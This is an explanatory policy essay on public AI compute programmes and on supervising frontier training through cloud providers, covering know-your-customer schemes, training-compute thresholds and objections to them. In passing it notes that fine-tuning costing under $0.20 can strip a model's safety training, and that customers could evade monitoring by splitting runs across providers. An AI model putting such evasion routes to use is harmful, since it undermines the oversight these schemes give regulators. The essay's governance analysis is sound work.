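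Apertus, a Swiss model, was never likely to beat the best commercial models, but it is a good result for research because its developers published the training data and methods as well as the parameters. Outside researchers can study how the data affected the model, which they can't do with most companies' models. The gain for national independence is modest, because Switzerland can train a useful model of its own but does so on American chips.

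India has given companies large grants of compute. In 2025 the startup Sarvam AI received the use of 4,096 H100s for six months, about 18 million GPU-hours, or nearly four times the largest request that MareNostrum 5 accepts. Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026. A grant this large to one company suits the aim of building national companies better than the aim of supporting hundreds of university groups.

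*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) connected about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states with AI resources in its first two and a half years. NSF counts over 800 research projects and thousands of students. These figures show the programme's reach, but not how many people applied, who was turned away or what the successful applicants could do that they couldn't have done otherwise.

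Programmes could cheaply measure what difference their compute makes. Where a committee scores applications, it can compare the results of projects just above the cut-off with those of projects just below, which should be nearly as good. Boudou and McKeon could measure the effect of American supercomputer time only because the formula left its allocation partly to luck. EuroHPC already requires users to submit a report when they finish (EuroHPC JU), but reports from successful applicants alone can't show what the compute changed.

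### Design choices

#### Own or rent

Owning chips is generally cheaper than renting them when demand is steady. Suppose a government buys a GPU with its share of networking for $30,000, then pays $4,000 a year for electricity, space and staff, for a total of $50,000 over five years. Renting the same chip at $2.50 an hour would cost as much after 20,000 hours, so owning is cheaper if the chip is busy more than about 46% of the time. These figures are illustrative. Public machines usually have plenty of steady demand, and EuroHPC warns scientists that parts of its systems may be unavailable because demand is high (EuroHPC JU).

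Ownership also protects users when rents rise, as they did in 2026. But a cluster falls behind as it ages. If the largest developers quadruple their compute each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, a public cluster that stays the same size goes from 1% of their compute to 0.25% within a year. A government that wants to keep pace has to plan for the next machine when it buys the first.

The gigafactory contracts mix the two. Public buyers promise to pay for computing time in advance, which helps the operator borrow, much as Nvidia's promises help neoclouds. Prices per unit of performance can't rise when a site expands in phase 2. The operator pays the running costs but will presumably include them in its price.

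Running costs are easy to overlook because public attention goes to the announcement of a new machine. A cluster that draws 5 megawatts uses about 44 million kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $6.6 million at an illustrative price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The programme also has to pay engineers to help researchers, such as biologists, get their code to run on 500 GPUs. NAIRR has the reverse problem because it has money for staff and coordination but must find the chips elsewhere.

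#### Many small grants or a few large ones

Small compute grants reach more people and spread the risk of backing a bad idea, while large ones allow work that no university could otherwise do, including training a model twice to test one design choice. A programme can offer both, as EuroHPC does, but the chips it allocates to large grants are unavailable for small ones.

Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, expects the agency to be "priced out" of the very highest end, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wants it to give many researchers access one level below, close enough to the frontier that a promising idea can move up. This is a sensible aim for a limited budget, though it means giving up on reproducing the largest training runs.

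How a programme chooses among applicants also affects who gets compute. First come, first served is fast and leaves little room for favouritism, which is why it works for EuroHPC's small grants. But it favours people who hear about a programme early and have their code ready. Committees can pick better projects but take longer and may prefer established researchers.

#### Vouchers or machines

A voucher lets a researcher or startup choose a cloud provider, and the government doesn't need to build anything. But during a shortage a voucher may buy very little, because providers want long contracts. If many people receive vouchers at once, part of the money will go to higher rental prices. Vouchers work better when the government also reserves capacity, which is roughly what India does by agreeing terms with providers before it subsidises users.

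Public computing programmes use the same scarce chips as everyone else, so when they buy a machine, another buyer has to wait. But they can serve people whom a company would turn away.

### Does the money go back to Nvidia and the hyperscalers?

Critics of the European plan object that the chips will still be American, Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help bidders get hardware. At Nvidia's recent gross margin of about 75%, about €75 of every €100 that a European consortium pays it for chips is gross profit, some of which Nvidia can spend on the research that keeps it ahead. The programme would then strengthen Nvidia, on which Europe already relies, even though it is meant to reduce dependence.

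Hyperscalers may also benefit, because the tender lets them be large customers of a gigafactory and exempts the services they sell there from most of its rules on European control. Europe could end up subsidising capacity for the companies it wanted an alternative to.

Supporters can fairly reply that refusing to buy Nvidia's chips would hurt European researchers much more than Nvidia, because public purchases are a small part of the company's sales, which reached $115.8 billion in a single quarter. Machines in Europe fall under European law, and a foreign company can't withdraw chips it has already sold. The tender requires bidders to plan for a European-controlled software system within four years of opening, and encourages European chips in phase 2. Users of the hyperscalers' capacity must still go through the site's screening.

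The case for public compute built on American chips is strongest for research, where it matters little who made the chip if the user is free to publish. It is weaker for national independence, because a country can keep running its machines but can't replace them without American companies and, depending on export rules, American permission. Buying from other chipmakers would help a little, but the AMD GPUs in LUMI and the Intel GPUs in one of the UK's machines also come from American companies. The plan to let hyperscalers fill a gigafactory is the hardest part to defend if they keep most of the capacity. Operators must present a timetable for widening their customer base, and public buyers could make later payments depend on meeting it.

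### Pooled compute and the commons

Universities can pool their own machines and set the rules together instead of relying on a company or a ministry for computing power. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for centuries. Ostrom found that shared resources tend to last when it is clear who belongs to the group, members contribute in proportion to what they take, they can change the rules, and someone they trust watches for cheating and punishes it mildly at first.

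Compute fits this theory in one important way, because a GPU that one group is using isn't available to another. Suppose ten universities own 100 GPUs each, and each wants to train a model that needs 30,000 GPU-days. Working alone, each would need 300 days. If they pool the GPUs and take turns, each run takes about 30 days. The tenth university finishes no later than it would have alone, and the others finish sooner, with no additional chips. Pooling also makes use of machines that would otherwise stand idle.

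Pooling also tempts members to withhold their GPUs. If one of ten universities withdraws its 100 GPUs but keeps its turn, its own run takes 33 days instead of 30, and it has 100 GPUs for other work. If all ten do this, the pool is empty. A commons therefore needs a rule that ties turns to contributions. That rule is hard to accept for a group that joined because it had no chips.

By Ostrom's test, neither NAIRR nor EuroHPC is much of a commons, though Garrido-Merchán counts both as ways of holding compute in common. In a commons, users would vote on how to divide the computing time. NAIRR's new centre will set up a forum for user feedback, but NSF and its partners will still make the decisions.

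NSF's planned regional hubs are closer to a commons. The agency will spend $100 million on up to ten groups of universities, state governments, companies and charities that pool their own compute. The money will pay for coordination and training. NSF quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as promising a scale that no single partner or federal programme could reach alone. How far a hub works as a commons will depend on whether its small colleges help to write the rules and what happens to its chips when a partner leaves.

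A pool can't have more compute than its members own. Even a hundred universities with 100 GPUs each would have 10,000 in total, about 0.6% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

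## Monitoring large users of compute through cloud providers

Cloud providers know roughly who is using their clusters and how much. A regulator can't easily see inside an AI laboratory, but when a laboratory rents 50,000 chips, its provider can see the contract, the electricity load and the monthly bill. The provider can also cut the laboratory off. Some researchers and governments therefore want to supervise frontier AI through cloud providers, which would give these companies a public duty in addition to their commercial power.

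### Why compute is easier to govern than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by a concentrated supply chain.

A large cluster is detectable because it needs a lot of power. A server with eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s would draw about 128 megawatts, not counting cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had more than 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023. Satellite images can show such a building, but not which model its chips are training.

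Compute is excludable because the owner of a chip can stop other people from using it. But anyone who has a copy of a model or algorithm can pass it on at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is also quantifiable, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's skill. An inspector can easily work out how much computing a cluster could do by counting its chips and looking up their speed, but not how capable a model trained on it will be.

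The AI chip supply chain is concentrated, so a government has to deal with only a few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this supply chain with the nuclear industry. Each type of sensitive equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

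These properties help a regulator find large training runs, but they are much less useful for tracking finished models. Running one copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips, and people can run copies anywhere. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how people use AI can't prevent the worst harms without rules on development too. Their case for regulating compute depends on new and dangerous capabilities still appearing first in models trained with a lot of compute.

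### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Airlines play a similar role when they check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding. Compute providers would protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report to the government, and restrict service for customers that break the rules.

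How well monitoring would work depends on what the provider knows. The table is based on work by Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of several.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer's name, payment details and login locations | Yes | Who says they are renting |
| Number and type of chips, and hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done |
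| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training or serving users |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | A closer estimate of the computing done |
| The customer's code, data and model settings | Normally not | What the model is and how the customer made it |

A provider can estimate a customer's compute from its billing records alone. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours rented and the fraction of peak speed it assumes the customer reached. The result includes all the customer's computing, such as failed experiments and running models for users, so it is an upper limit for any single training run.

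A provider can try to tell training from other work by looking at chip use and internet traffic. A frontier training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and sends little data to the internet, while a chatbot constantly exchanges data with its users. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software used such measurements to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify.

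Software that identifies frontier training runs would produce many false alarms even if it were 95% accurate, because such runs are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 20 of them frontier training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 19 of the 20 training runs and 49 of the other 980 jobs, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged jobs would be false alarms. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing and using the software to check the declarations.

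The provider could not learn from any of these measurements whether a model could help someone make a weapon, or whether the developer had tested it. To find that out, the provider would have to read the customer's code and data, which its contracts normally forbid. Some newer chips have a protected area that lets a customer prove a fact about its work, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated this for real AI workloads.

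#### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A 2025 case shows how a provider can act on its own records, although it concerned surveillance rather than training frontier models. In August, the Guardian and other outlets reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibited this and asked a law firm to review the allegations. In September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

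Reuters (2025) reported that evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services supported the Guardian's account. Providers have this kind of information about every customer. But Microsoft began its review only after journalists published the allegations, so the case is better evidence that providers can use these records to check an allegation than to detect a problem on their own.

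Microsoft could stop only its own services. Unnamed intelligence sources told the Guardian that the Israeli military unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. Unless cloud providers follow a common rule, a customer refused by one can look for another.

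### A know-your-customer scheme

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a supplier to check and record who its customers are. Banks have followed such rules for decades. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapt them to compute, roughly as follows:

1. The government sets a trigger, measured as a total number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting near the compute used to train models like GPT-4. Providers would also get early warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50% and 80% of the trigger.
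2. Before a customer reaches the trigger, the provider identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. The provider checks the details against government registers.
3. The customer explains what the compute is for. The provider watches for use that doesn't fit, such as a training pattern from a customer who said it would only run a finished model.
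4. The provider tells the government about customers that match a high-risk profile. One sign might be unclear funding, and another a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.
5. The provider keeps a record of each customer to whom it grants or refuses compute above the trigger.
6. If a customer breaks the rules, the government can order the provider to pause or end the service. It can fine providers that ignore their duties.

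Egan and Heim argue that renting out chips through the cloud gives a government finer control than banning chip exports. A provider can limit or stop a rental at any time, but nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

Banking also shows how such rules can fail. American regulators didn't enforce reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. The rules are expensive too. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, though a scheme for frontier AI would cover far fewer customers.

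#### The American proposal

In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed know-your-customer rules for American cloud providers and the foreign companies that resell their services. The proposal rests on a 2021 presidential order on cyberattacks and a 2023 order on AI, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

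The proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's scheme because providers would have to verify all their foreign customers, however small. They would also have to report foreign customers' large AI training runs. But the proposal was narrower in that American customers would face no checks, although most frontier developers are American.

The rule was still a proposal when AGORA, a database of AI laws, last collected a copy in March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order on AI, which removed part of the rule's basis. He had signed the 2021 order himself, so the identity checks could survive without the rest. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department still intends to finish the rule. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is not a substitute, because it covers only data centres outside the United States.

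### Training-compute thresholds

Several laws already use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. These duties fall on the developers, not on cloud providers.

| Law | Threshold in operations | What happens above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^23, as a guideline | A model that can generate text, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings stricter duties |
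| California's frontier AI act, in force since January 2026 | 10^26, including later modifications by the developer | Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, with more duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10^26 | Developers have safety and reporting duties |

The presumption at 10^25 is rebuttable, so a developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required operators of large clusters to check their customers, but the governor vetoed it.

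These numbers can be converted into compute by assuming that an H100 in a training run achieves 35% of its peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. It would then do about 346 trillion operations per second, or 3 × 10^19 a day, slightly less than the speed assumed earlier for public machines.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
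| 1,000 | 11 months | 9 years |
| 10,000 | 33 days | 330 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 33 days |

At $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $16 million and a run of 10^26 about $160 million. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s running at 34% of peak speed for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations. By the figures used here, 60,000 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, and about 37,000 would be enough to reach 10^26.

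The table also implies that a customer with 100,000 H100s would go from 80% to 100% of a 10^26 trigger in less than a week. That leaves little time to investigate the customer's owners, so the provider would have to do its checks before signing the contract. Egan and Heim expect this to be practical because customers have to request that many chips in advance and usually negotiate such orders with a sales team.

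The estimate is sensitive to the assumed speed. If a provider assumed that chips always ran at full speed, it would record 10^26 operations from a 10,000-chip customer after 117 days, when the customer had done about a third of that. Assuming full speed identifies every customer who crosses the threshold, but it also flags customers who are far below it.

Strong models can fall below all the thresholds that bring serious duties. If its chips ran at 35% of peak speed, DeepSeek's V3 training run used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, although V3 roughly matched GPT-4o on benchmarks. Because efficiency keeps improving, a fixed threshold will miss more capable models each year. Lowering it regularly would catch them, but also more harmless ones. Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly with industry, and say it could rise if society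 became better at handling the risks.

### Objections to monitoring

#### Privacy and trade secrets

Egan and Heim expect companies to resist any scheme that exposes their data. They reply that a provider can apply a threshold using the hours and chips it already bills for. Cloud contracts would not need to change much.

That addresses the worry about customers' files better than the worry about trade secrets. The date and size of a training run are valuable to a provider that sells a competing model. If Anthropic had to declare the purpose of each large rental to Google, Google would learn about the next version of Claude from those declarations. The government could avoid this by collecting the declarations itself. Heim and colleagues suggest that, before granting access, a provider could ask for proof that a developer has notified the government. A certificate would be enough, so the provider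 wouldn't need to see the plan.

#### Cost to small providers

A neocloud with 2,000 H100s would need at least four and a half years to perform 10^26 operations for one customer, so a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme with that threshold would hardly affect it. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, it could reach the threshold in about five and a half months and would need a compliance process.

The objection is much stronger against the 2024 American proposal, which would make providers verify every foreign customer. If a compliance team cost $2 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a provider earning $20 million and 0.02% for one earning $10 billion. Some small providers would give up foreign customers, who would then go to the hyperscalers.

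#### Work spread over several providers

If Anthropic split 10^26 operations equally among three of its suppliers, each would count about 3.3 × 10^25, and none would see a customer reach 10^26.

A single frontier training run is easier to monitor than computing spread across several providers, because it needs one tightly connected cluster and so usually has one provider. Sastry and colleagues note that training across many data centres could weaken this advantage if it became practical. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record how fast a customer could compute as well as the total compute it has used, since a very large cluster deserves attention before the customer has used it much.

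Providers could also compare records, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim want the Justice Department and the FTC to publish guidance on this. The two agencies have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Alternatively, each provider could report to the government, which would add up the totals, so competitors would not need to discuss their customers with each other.

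Some customers will try to evade any scheme, so it would need investigators and penalties as well as forms.

#### Capability gained after training

A threshold on training compute assumes that a model's abilities are mostly settled when training ends, but developers can add a lot afterwards with relatively little compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that developers can also get better answers from a finished model by running many copies on the same question and choosing the best result.

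Gomes argues that the rules have a serious gap because they miss modifications that remove a model's safety training. He cites 2024 research in which such a modification cost less than $0.20, far too little to reach any compute threshold. Anyone can modify an open-weight model on their own computer, without using a cloud provider.

California's rule partly addresses this by counting the compute a developer uses for later modifications. Providers could also monitor heavy use of finished models, since answering millions of questions also takes many chips. Neither measure would catch a small, harmful change. Sastry and colleagues accept that small specialised models can also be dangerous and that compute rules have to work alongside other safeguards. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on thresholds alone, but a weaker reason not to use them to find the few developers that a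 regulator should examine first.

### Does supervision depend on concentrated ownership?

Compute is easier to supervise when it has fewer owners. Belfield considers it an advantage that international rules could focus on the 5 to 10 largest companies. Policies that spread chips among more owners, such as separating businesses or supporting neoclouds, might therefore make supervision harder.

Dividing compute among more owners can make frontier training harder to supervise, but the effect depends on the size of each owner's cluster. Suppose a government divided the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 equally among 100 owners. Each would have about 17,400 and could finish a run of 10^26 operations in just over six months, so the regulator would have to watch all 100. If the government divided the chips among 1,000 owners, each would need more than five years for the same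 run. There would then be no frontier runs to supervise, and little chance that any owner could compete with the leaders.

A hundred owners is not many for a regulator, since American bank supervisors deal with thousands of banks. The convenience of having very few owners is therefore a weak reason to accept today's concentration, although it makes sense to start with the largest.

Concentrated ownership also weakens supervision, because a provider is a poor check on its own AI lab. Google, Meta and SpaceX own the hardware that their AI developers use. Epoch AI estimates that these three had about 3.2 million (52%) of the 6.1 million H100e that the five largest developers used at the end of 2025. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to compute that a company uses internally, but then the company would be reporting on itself. Much of the rest belonged to cloud companies that compete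 with the developers renting it.

A regulator would depend on cloud providers for records, and probably for much of its technical knowledge. Egan and Heim warn that providers know far more than a new regulator would, and recommend using outside experts to guard against regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Microsoft has called for know-your-customer rules, which would cost it relatively little, and it may also believe they are needed. Sastry and colleagues discuss the danger of centralising power, though five of the paper's 19 authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation.

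Monitoring rules could help a cloud provider shut out a rival. If the law lets providers pause service to suspicious customers, a provider could cite suspicion as a reason to delay a competitor's training run, and few outsiders could judge whether the suspicion was honest. To limit this, a government could require providers to get its approval before suspending a frontier developer, except in an emergency, and give the developer a quick way to appeal.

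The same records could also expose unfair treatment. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would record each large request that it granted or refused. If it also recorded the date and the reason it gave, a competition authority could compare how it treated one of its rivals and a bank that asked for the same chips in the same month. Egan and Heim designed the records for security investigations, so the law would have to allow their use in competition cases.

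### The antitrust exemption dispute

Safety rules and competition came into conflict in 2026, when AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out.

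The companies have a plausible reason to ask. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products is normally an antitrust violation, even if they believe it makes the public safer. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to those that don't.

The administration's accusation is plausible too. Companies in a race spend heavily to stay level, and a joint slowdown would let all of them save money while keeping their lead. They could also write the terms to suit themselves, for example by allowing only companies with an expensive safety programme to train models above a certain size. But "moat-digging" describes what the companies would gain, and isn't evidence of why they asked.

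Whether a slowdown would help newcomers depends partly on what happens to the chips it frees. Suppose the five largest developers all use half their compute for research and training, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, and agree to cut that half by a fifth. They would free about 610,000 H100e, nearly as much as SpaceXAI had in total at the end of 2025. If those chips reached the rental market, newcomers could rent more compute, perhaps at lower prices. During a shortage, though, the five would more likely use the chips to serve their own customers, which would earn them more and leave newcomers as short of compute as before.

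An independent auditor would be a better choice than cloud providers to verify a slowdown. Cloud providers can count chips and hours, but Google, for instance, would be a party to the agreement, a supplier to another party and the checker of both.

Congress and regulators also have alternatives to a broad exemption. Congress could limit training by law, and companies that complied would not need a private agreement. Regulators could instead permit a narrow exchange of safety information, as the antitrust agencies did for information about cyberattacks. If Congress did grant an exemption, it could make it temporary, leave small developers out of the restrictions and forbid the companies from discussing prices or customers. Each condition would make the agreement less useful for keeping out competitors, so the companies' willingness to accept such terms would be better evidence of their motives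 than the original request.

### Monitoring compute that many people share

Governments can widen access to compute and still monitor large training runs, as long as the additional users rent or share compute rather than own it. A university cluster, for example, can serve a thousand research groups and have one operator who knows how much each group uses.

Gomes argues that restrictions without an alternative drive people towards unsupervised providers and illegal supply chains. He expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more computing where someone can audit it. The argument seems right for researchers and small companies, who want affordable chips and have little to hide. It is weaker for people who want to avoid supervision, as Gomes accepts.

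Belfield proposes a similar bargain between countries, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. An International AI Agency would promote research and shared access while checking that members had proper rules for frontier AI. Only members that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. Companies would face the same condition at home, and would have to submit to oversight before they could assemble a very large cluster.

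Data centres would send the agency's auditors anonymous usage reports. In one proposal that Belfield cites, an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the customer's work. Belfield thinks the full arrangement could take years or decades to build.

This bargain gives countries a reason to accept inspections, but it also lets whoever controls access to chips withhold it. If the United States had that control, other governments would depend on American decisions as much as they do under export controls. An agency in which those governments had votes and a right to appeal would be fairer, but the United States would have to give up some of its power over chip exports to create it.

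Garrido-Merchán adopts Ostrom's principle that the people who monitor a shared resource should answer to its users. The members of a university compute pool could elect an auditor, publish how much compute each group received and let groups challenge the figures. A national regulator would still need reports of unusually large runs, because a pool's members might all benefit from a project that was dangerous to other people. The auditor could report only those runs, so a student with four GPUs wouldn't have to explain her work to anyone outside the pool.
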